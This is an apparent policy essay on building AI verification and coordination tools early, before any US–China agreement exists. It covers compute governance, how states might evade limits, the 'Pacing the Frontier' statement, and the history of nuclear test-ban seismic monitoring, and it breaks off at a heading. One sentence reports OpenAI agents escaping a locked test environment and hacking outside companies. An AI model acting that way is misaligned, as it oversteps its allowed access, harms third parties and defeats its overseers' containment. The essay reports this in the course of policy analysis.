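# Building verification and coordination technology early enough to make AI agreements possible

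## What would states need in order to trust an AI agreement?

An international AI agreement is a promise between governments to limit how their companies and agencies build or use the most capable AI systems. Researchers have drafted several, but the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, do not trust each other to comply. The standard remedy in arms control is verification, the means by which one party judges whether another is complying. Most of the equipment needed to verify an AI agreement exists only as designs or early prototypes. Some researchers, companies and policy groups propose building it now, before governments have agreed on anything, along with devices that would make an agreement hard to break and AI systems that could help negotiators and inspectors.

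### Why two states can both want restraint and still race

Suppose two states both fear advanced AI. Each would rather that both hold back than that both race, since a race would leave both living with systems that nobody has had time to make safe. But each would most like to race while the other holds back, and would least like to hold back while the other races. If the rival holds back, racing gains a lead, and if the rival races, holding back means falling behind for little added safety. Racing is therefore the better choice for each state whatever the other does, so both race and get a result they like less than joint restraint.

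Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to AI companies, each of which would fall behind if it slowed down alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives an example involving states. Suppose a careless developer's AI system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one of two states secures its systems, terrorists can still use the other state's systems to arm themselves against it, and it has weakened its own AI industry.

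Some states may prefer joint restraint even to winning, and so have no reason to cheat. But they will still race if they believe a rival is about to. If this fear is the only obstacle to an agreement, good evidence that the rival is showing restraint removes it. If a state is also tempted to cheat, verification helps only if it detects cheating early enough, and the response is severe enough, to make cheating not worth the risk.

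Companies inside one country are in a similar trap, but unlike two rival states, they have a government above them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged in August 2026 that domestic enforcement may already be feasible through the threat of legal action alone, though it could leave American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

### Why the rules attach to chips

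A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights along the way. In inference, someone runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both consist of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP, and a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it took. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but models produce so many answers that inference takes up most of the world's AI computing power, according to estimates collected in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024).

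The arithmetic happens on AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare them on one scale. Developers install thousands of these chips together in data centres, with fast links between them and heavy cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

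That bulk is one of four reasons they give for governing AI through computing power, or compute. Large clusters are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed, and very few firms make them. The other ingredients of AI lack these properties. Data, algorithms and finished weights are files, which anyone with a copy can easily duplicate. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled researchers are scarce, but their talent is hard to measure, and their civil liberties limit how they can be governed.

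The fourth reason, the small number of makers, holds at nearly every step of production. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor, and TSMC also packages the memory and processor together (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's ownership data, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

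AI chips are easier to count at some of these steps than at others. Epoch AI found that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced processor output. (Its components explorer puts their share of packaging at 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded.) Most of the remaining processor output goes into phones, PCs and networking gear. An inspector at the packaging line would therefore see mostly AI chips, while one at the fabrication plant would have to pick them out from a much larger number of other chips.

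The supply chain's choke points are concentrated in the United States and friendly countries, though, and the US government has used them since October 2022 to keep advanced chips from China. Epoch AI estimates that five chip suppliers account for the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power, and only one of them, Huawei, is Chinese. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls closed that market. Because those parts have already shipped, no future scheme can track them from the factory. Some critics also worry that the controls are pushing China to build its own supply chain sooner, which would make chips harder to count in the country where the United States most wants them counted.

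Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer rules that ban dangerous development and deployment directly. They think nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write such rules, so they settle for checking that chips are not being used for large training runs. A FLOP limit also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, which can be done in a smaller facility.

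### The tools, and an agreement to test them on

The proposed tools fall into four families. Tools for finding chips, such as satellite images, sales records and signals that narrow down a chip's location, show how many chips a state has and where they are. Tools for checking use, such as power meters, taps on network cables and spot checks that re-run a sample of the work, show whether chips are doing what their owner declared. Binding commitments prevent a state from breaking a promise, slow it down or penalise it for doing so. For example, a chip could stop working unless both parties renew its licence. Negotiation aids are AI systems that help the parties find terms they can both accept, or that inspect one side's secrets and report only whether that side is keeping the deal.

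A simple imaginary agreement helps show what each tool would contribute. States A and B agree that their declared data centres may run existing AI models but may not train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government above the same threshold. No publicly known model had reached it when Sastry and colleagues wrote a few months later, but the compute used to train notable models was doubling about every six months, so frontier models would soon have exceeded a fixed limit.

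The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed the developer gets in practice, times the number of seconds. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and 40 percent is a reasonable working assumption for the share achieved. At that rate, ten thousand H100s do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 290 days, while a hundred thousand take 29 days. So if A knows how many chips B has, it can work out how quickly B could break the limit. But A still can't tell whether B is doing so, because B could use the chips to answer questions lawfully today and switch them to training tomorrow.

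To trust the agreement, A would have to establish a number of separate facts about B, and B the same facts about A:

- B has declared its data centres, with the right number of chips in each.
- B has no large stock of undeclared chips, or "hidden capacity".
- New chips go from the factory to declared sites and nowhere else.
- The declared work accounts for all the computing that B's declared chips do.
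- That work really is inference on existing models, or training below the limit.
- Several small training runs are not slices of one big one.
- B is not renting chips in a third country to do the forbidden training there.
- The monitoring equipment is free of tampering, and it does not pass B's secrets to A or A's to B.

The list mostly unpacks a scheme from Baker and colleagues, who separate checks on declared computing from checks that nothing undeclared is going on. They add a rule of thumb that explains why the items cannot substitute for one another. A state that means to cheat will pick the route on which it is least likely to be caught. If A would detect a false workload declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only twice in ten, B will hide a data centre, and A's real chance of catching it is two in ten. Extra money spent on the workload check would change nothing. (The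 rule can even flatter the system, since B might spread small violations over several routes.)

Some items make others easier. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if the parties can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden capacity only at the start of the agreement, because no new chips can leak into secret sites afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect this search to be the first item to fail as the forbidden activity requires fewer chips.

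Protecting secrets conflicts with the other requirements, because each state wants to see as much as possible of the other's computing while showing as little as possible of its own. Model weights, algorithms and user data are worth stealing, and even basic facts such as location or total capacity can reveal strategic information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats this problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. Much of the engineering in this field aims to reduce that trade-off.

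Even with every item settled, A would know only whether B had kept to the rule. Whether 10^26 FLOP was the right threshold and what A would do if B broke the rule are separate questions. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects but mostly leaves the consequences to states, chiefly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies supported building such tools in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, and that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government support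 international work on the technology and governance arrangements that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533 signatures, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories were a small share of staff, about 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, according to an estimate quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. But senior researchers signed disproportionately, and Anthropic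 and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, though some coverage overstated the request, such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". This oversimplifies the signatories' views. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, commented beside his signature that survival requires coordinating to slow the race. The wording was vague enough for people with quite different views to sign, which Mowshowitz considers its great merit. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism Mowshowitz reprints, thinks the vagueness plays down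 a real chance of human extinction.

"Pacing" means deliberately limiting the speed of the riskiest AI development without halting all of it. The signatories did not say how to do this, but IFP proposed a method in its August report. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. Government would intervene only if a company crossed a threshold, giving it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research. The company could use them to spread existing capabilities, through more inference and new applications, or to make further automation safer, by improving the models or making society more resilient to them. IFP says AI capabilities might still improve much faster under this approach than they do today.

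The hypothetical agreement between A and B is a crude version of the same idea, because it bans large training runs but lets the chips be used for inference. It leaves a loophole for automated AI research, which is what the signatories worry about most. Much of that research is inference, with finished models writing code and designing experiments. B could use its permitted inference for this work, keep every training run under the limit, and still develop algorithms that need far less than 10^26 FLOP to do what the limit was meant to prevent.

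A pacing agreement would therefore need to establish at least one fact beyond the eight above, namely what the inference is for. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the matter, suggests a partial solution in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. One of its example claims is that the model a company runs for its internal research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. An inspector might confirm this without learning what the model is working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research itself, covering covert projects and the organisations that do the research as well as declared chips.

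## Why build the tools before there is an agreement?

The engineers working on these tools have no treaty to build them for. Advocates give their reasons for starting anyway in pieces, across reports, interviews and open letters. Put together, the pieces make an argument with five premises:

1. In some plausible futures, states will want an international limit on AI development.
2. With today's tools they could check only a crude limit, or would have to accept very intrusive inspections.
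3. Better tools take years to build and test.
4. Work done now would bring those tools forward.
5. The work does little harm, even if no agreement ever comes.

If all five are true, it makes sense to start before any government has settled what it wants to check.

The argument applies a principle called differential technology development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't stop a feasible and lucrative technology, but can affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He concluded that they should "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives low-emission energy as an example. It adds that the principle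 is useful only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing, and finds that both are sometimes possible. It is not always easy to tell which technologies to accelerate, though. Bostrom's list included surveillance, because it helps to enforce rules, but also superintelligence, because it would help with other risks.

### The evidence for each premise

Forecasts, incidents and the judgement of people close to the technology suggest that AI might need to be limited in some futures. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, Axios reported. None of this shows that a limit will be necessary, but the case for preparing only requires that one might be. Dean Ball of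 OpenAI, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, says he does not know whether or when anyone will need to slow AI down, but thinks there should be a plan for how to do it. The limit would have to be international because one country acting alone can't gain much time. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months.

Baker and colleagues judge that states could set up whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around monitoring on or beside the chips until research makes substantial progress. Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at IFP, gives a similar assessment in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. He thinks states could put together a basic scheme within about a year using human inspectors and the security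 features already on chips, but that anyone prepared to tamper with the chips could easily break it. His team estimates that inspectors would need about 10,000 visits a year to be 90 percent confident that the world's 20 million or so AI chips are where they should be. That is more than three times the roughly 3,000 inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency makes each year, and the visits would not show what the chips are doing.

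The claim that better tools take years is based on production schedules and the record of earlier hardware projects. Fist, for example, estimates that a change in chip design takes at least two years.

The claim that work now would make the tools available sooner is harder to support, because it depends on when they would have been ready otherwise. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from how little work is under way.

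One argument for building the tools early is that doing so would do little harm. IFP recommends only measures that cost little, or have clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. Verification tools could meet that test because they have other uses. Chips that report their location would make chip smuggling harder, and AI companies could use verification tools to prove to one another that they had kept dangerous virology data out of training. But Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, so the amount of harm depends on how engineers design the tools and who controls them.

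### How pacing could turn into pausing

IFP's main argument for targeted tools is that without them, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. Inspectors can use a power meter to confirm that a data centre is off, but they cannot yet reliably tell permitted from forbidden work in one that is running. Two states that wanted a verifiable limit would therefore have to switch off far more computing than either considers dangerous, and many governments would rather have no agreement than accept that.

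Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view. They treat shutting down a monitored facility completely as a last resort that already works, and expect more precise tools to increase political will by letting permitted work continue. People who want all frontier development to stop need those tools less, but they would still need ways to find hidden chips.

Governments have already used blunt measures at home. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls. IFP fears that if AI causes serious harm before anyone has prepared a better response, public anger could lead to a measure like the proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a measure would also block the use of AI to solve other problems.

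Crude verification may also be too expensive to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted development would reach the frozen frontier. The other country would have less time to respond, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring. Cooperation can last only while this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

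In Gan's worked example, that point comes after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. Gan assumed the inputs, so the exact months are not a sound basis for planning, but the example shows that cheaper monitoring can decide whether an agreement is possible. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets a state might lose to inspectors, so the model probably understates the advantage of less intrusive tools.

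### A very small field

IFP reports that "barely 50 people" in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. Fist puts the number of engineers at "definitely less than 50" and says he has dealt with practically all of them. He works at IFP, so the two estimates are probably not independent. By this count, about 26 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* for every person working on the tools it requested.

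The prototypes are still small. Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs samples of declared work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine learning conference, gives a schematic design for a device that would tap a cluster's network traffic and keep evidence for later checks. None of these is close to monitoring a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

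The field is so small that one more good team could noticeably change which tools are ready in a few years. There are people to recruit, since by Fist's account many thousands already work on problems such as whether a chip resists tampering. Amodo dates the field to a paper published a month before the release of GPT-3, which makes it about six years old, a long time to get to a single rack. The cause could be a lack of money, the difficulty of the problem, or the lack of a customer. IFP emphasises money, noting that rack-scale AI systems can cost over $3 million, too much for most university labs, and that industry sees no clear product to sell. Early funding would make the tools ready sooner if money is the main obstacle, but it would do less if the problem is simply very hard.

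### What the option is worth

Like a financial option, tools built early are valuable only if an opportunity to use them arises. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance of a political opening, a period when both governments would sign an agreement if they could verify it. Suppose the tools have a 60 percent chance of being ready for that opening if work starts now, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Then starting now is worth 20% × (60% − 20%), or 8 percent of the value of an agreement. The table shows the effect of raising each input by ten percentage points in turn.

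| Input raised by ten points | Calculation | Share of an agreement's value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% × (60% − 20%) | 8% |
| Chance of an opening | 30% × (60% − 20%) | 12% |
| Chance of readiness with early work | 20% × (70% − 20%) | 10% |
| Chance of readiness without early work | 20% × (60% − 30%) | 6% |

A one-point change in the chance of an opening changes the result more than a one-point change in any other input. That chance is also very hard to estimate, because openings can appear suddenly. Tristan Harris, who hosted the podcast, said that three months earlier people would have thought it crazy to expect the United States and China to discuss coordinating on AI. Then their leaders met, and President Trump said afterwards that cooperation on safeguards was on the table. Harris and Fist both attribute the change to the shock of Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to carry out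 cyberattacks.

The chance that the tools would be ready without early work deserves as much attention, because reasonable people could disagree widely about it. If governments could build the tools quickly once they wanted an agreement, that chance might be 55 percent instead of 20, and early work would be worth only 1 percent of an agreement's value.

The financial cost matters much less. A $100 million programme, also an invented figure, would break even at 8 percent if an agreement were worth $1.25 billion. If the chance of an opening were only 2 percent, the agreement would have to be worth $12.5 billion, which is still small compared with the damage a serious AI catastrophe could do. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. However, the calculation should count only the value a targeted agreement adds to any crude one that states could have reached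 anyway. That added value could even be negative if the agreement delayed useful AI and made nobody much safer.

### Objections to starting early

A sceptic could reply that demand has to come first. A government that badly wants to check something can spend billions and enlist the best chip designers and its own intelligence agencies, so the work fifty people did a few years earlier would hardly matter. Baker and colleagues favour early work, but some of their evidence supports the sceptic. They cite the responses to the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as signs that a grave threat can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. People who build early also have to guess what governments will want. Amodo acknowledges that it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most. Without that guidance, engineers could spend years on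 a proof that no negotiator needs.

Money speeds up some jobs much more than others. A government can hire inspectors and buy power meters fairly quickly. It is much harder to speed up work that must be done in sequence, such as designing secure hardware, making it, letting attackers break it and redesigning it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends starting early on this kind of work in particular, because a crisis may not leave time for it.

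The guessing problem is also smaller than it looks. Baker and colleagues point out that many different rules all require inspectors to establish which models, data and code a developer used. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, the other guest on the podcast, argues that engineers therefore don't need to wait for consensus on what to govern. Her argument is more convincing for shared components than for complete systems. The objection is a good reason to fund general-purpose parts that are slow to develop early, such as tamper-resistant enclosures and secure chip features, and to leave whatever a government could buy in a few months until later.

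Another worry is that the search for perfect verification will become an excuse for delay. A government that dislikes an agreement can always ask for one more study, and advocates who stress how immature the tools are make this easier. Egan told the Center for Humane Technology that doubts about whether underground nuclear tests could be distinguished from earthquakes slowed progress towards a test ban for quite a while. She concludes that states should start with imperfect tools and improve them as failures appear. IFP expects that governments may want an agreement before the targeted tools exist, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. Advocates could make it harder to keep raising the standard by saying in advance how much verification is enough for each kind of agreement.

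Finally, advocates might do more good by putting their effort into political will, since having the tools ready is useless if there is never an opening for an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists substantial political will among the requirements for its methods to work. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubts that the employees' letter will change anything, because American policy is not to cede control of key military technology to international bodies.

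In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) think verification could create some of the political will for an agreement. They quote Vice President Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States would pause AI if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause. Verification is meant to remove that fear, though a politician who opposed a pause for other reasons could give the same answer.

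Political will and tools also make each other more valuable. In the made-up example, a campaign that raised the chance of an opening from 20 to 30 percent would add 2 percentage points to the chance of an agreement if the tools were 20 percent likely to be ready, and 6 points if they were 60 percent likely. Campaigning and building tools compete for donors' money and lawmakers' attention, but much less for people, because an engineer who can make a chip enclosure tamper-proof may not be especially good at persuading senators.

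## Did better detection make nuclear test bans possible?

Advocates of building AI verification early often cite the ban on nuclear testing. Tim Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that seismic monitoring made the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty possible, because without it nobody could have checked for underground tests. Amodo names Project Vela, the American research programme behind much of that monitoring, as an inspiration for AI. If they are right, poor detection was once the one obstacle whose removal would have produced a test ban. The history supports that claim better for some years than for others.

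### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris and sends out sound and radio waves. If a state sets off the bomb deep enough underground, the debris stays there, and in the 1950s the only sign at a distance was the shaking of the ground. Earthquakes shake the ground too. About ten a day produce waves as strong as those from a 1.7-kiloton test, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the fullest technical history of the early talks. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15.)

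In 1958, seismologists relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations should first move down. But background noise often hides the first movement, and the method turned out to be very unreliable.

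Comparing two kinds of seismic wave worked much better. P-waves travel through the Earth's deep interior, while surface waves spread along its surface. Explosions make weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong P-waves. In Nevada, the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large on average. Many events don't require this comparison because they start far out at sea or deeper than anyone could place a bomb.

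Small tests remain difficult to identify. Their surface waves are the first to be lost in background noise, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The strength of the signal also depends on the ground. American scientists found that a test in loose sediment produces a signal one-fourteenth as large as the same test in granite.

### The Geneva network and the big hole

In July 1958 scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to police a test ban. President Eisenhower thought technical studies had to come before any political decision, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had argued that experts could not solve a political problem.

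The experts had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts worldwide. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. This network would identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion.

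That left an estimated 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the instruments could not pinpoint an event, so each team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles. The experts never agreed on who would order a visit. The Western side wanted every unidentified event to lead to one, and the Soviet side wanted a veto.

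The technical agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, so the network's threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than five. Then Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation described a way to cheat, called decoupling. If a state set off its bomb in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion could then look like a one-kiloton one.

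*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) shows from the transcripts that scientists from both sides quarrelled over nearly everything when they met again in late 1959. The Americans concluded that a one-kiloton test would register at magnitude 3.65, while the Soviets concluded from the same explosions that it would register at 4.2. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the difference was large. The American figure implied that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as such a test, while the final Soviet figure implied only 3,000.

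Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The political commentator Robert Gilpin, writing in 1962, accused Soviet scientists of specious arguments and contrived technicalities. Barth disagrees, because he found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own case or that Washington had told its scientists to stress disagreement. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a ban, presented the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed a ban. The data were sparse enough that honest people could interpret them in opposite ways.

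Later measurements favoured the optimists at the main Soviet test site and neither side in Nevada. Formulas that Richards and Zavales quote give a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada, halfway between the two estimates, and about 4.45 at the Soviet site, above even the Soviet estimate. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

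Decoupling also proved less useful to a cheat than the theory suggested. The largest recorded reduction in seismic signal is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and hard rock would probably give 20 to 40, according to a 2012 National Academies study that Liang (2026) summarises in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The cavity is also hard to dig. American researchers planned a $3.2 million cavity for a 0.1-kiloton test. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity, and they were not trying to keep the work secret.

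### Project Vela and the number of inspections

The White House responded to the Nevada data by convening a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) complained that seismology had received less support than many other sciences. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology, and the panel outlined improvements that would cost about $18 million a year. The government largely followed this advice, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran the work as Project Vela.

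Vela paid for about 125 standardised stations around the world, most of them outside the United States, and for large arrays of seismometers. Its researchers found that instruments in deep boreholes picked out signals five to ten times better. They also found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 a year, not 100 as earlier estimated.

Some early results made a ban look harder to police. In 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton device in New Mexico, about 350 metres down. Seismologists working from the signals estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, where it could only have been an earthquake. Their estimated location was also so far off that the real site lay outside the area Soviet negotiators would have let inspectors search.

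In March 1962, American and British experts still saw no prospect of proving from seismic signals alone that an event was an explosion, according to *Telegram From the Department of State* (1962). The surface-wave comparison changed that, but the first large study of it appeared only in 1963. The Berkner panel had listed surface waves as a promising approach in 1959 and conservatively estimated that they would identify a quarter of earthquakes in the relevant range.

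Even so, Vela changed the negotiations. Fewer suspicious earthquakes meant fewer inspections, and the American demand fell.

| Date | Yearly inspections in the Soviet Union that Washington asked for | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No fixed quota |
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The remaining gap over the number of inspections looks small enough to split, but a misunderstanding may have made it harder to close. Kennedy (1963) tried to clear up the misunderstanding in his December 1962 *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. Khrushchev believed that the American ambassador had offered two to four inspections, while the ambassador insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspection unnecessary in general and had accepted two or three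 solely to reach an agreement. His government feared that inspectors would spy. Better seismology could reduce the number of visits but could not prevent spying during them, and neither side had a seismological reason for choosing three over eight.

### The 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The Cuban Missile Crisis had made both leaders more eager to reach an agreement. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but provides for no inspections or monitoring body. Each side relied on its own sensors, aircraft and intelligence, known as national technical means, which it used without the other's permission.

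Detection clearly helped to set the treaty's scope, but it doesn't fully explain it. A Pentagon panel had warned in 1962 that tests in space would be hard to detect, but the negotiators banned them anyway. A treaty based only on what instruments could detect would have banned large underground tests. The negotiators permitted underground tests of any size, although Western stations had quickly identified a Soviet one of 40 to 50 kilotons in 1962. In 1960 both governments had come close to banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, but they disagreed over inspections and over whether to suspend smaller tests as well.

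Richards and Zavales say that the low opinion of seismology at the time "helped strongly" to prevent a full ban. They also think that monitoring was much better than the key advisers claimed, and that governments were asking scientists how much uncertainty is acceptable, which is a political question. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts more weight on politics. It treats the limited treaty as "a deeper failure" and traces it to political dilemmas in London, Moscow and Washington.

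The political reading explains more of what happened next. Richards and Zavales themselves note that a full ban would probably have lacked the votes in the US Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted the number of inspections the Americans wanted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty only on condition that extensive underground testing continued. They wanted to improve American weapons, and better seismometers could not have changed that. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

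Detecting a violation did not always lead to a complaint. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, which the treaty forbids. American officials noticed "technical violations" by the Soviet Union, but the two governments had an informal understanding not to criticize each other publicly, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

### The argument over 150 kilotons

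Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963. Governments did not return to the full ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union instead signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Everyone could detect explosions of that size, but measuring their yield was a new problem.

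Hot, soft rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. The same bomb therefore registers at a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. The formulas in Richards and Zavales show how badly this could mislead an analyst. If *m* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons, then

- in Nevada, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- in Kazakhstan, *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

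A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would register at about magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts made some allowance for the difference but argued for years about how much, and some officials accused Moscow of cheating. Arguments over cheating stalled the treaty in the Senate, as Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

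In 1988 the two governments tried to settle the matter with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The visitors placed a cable in the ground near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. They could calculate the yield from this without making assumptions about hundreds of kilometres of rock. In 1990 the governments added a protocol allowing such measurements, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and it entered into force that December.

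This is probably the best case for the view that technology made an agreement possible, because a measurement addressed a specific technical dispute. But the treaty already existed, and both governments had said in 1976 that they would respect its limit. The measurement also required Soviet leaders to let American scientists and their equipment into a nuclear test site, which their predecessors had refused to do. By 1988 the Cold War was winding down, and it is hard to say how much the cable contributed.

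Talks on a full ban had meanwhile failed again, even though seismologists had been comparing surface waves for over a decade by 1978. In July of that year, President Carter's secretary of state and his arms control director told him that a full ban was central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to documents that the National Security Archive released.

### The full ban, and why it is not in force

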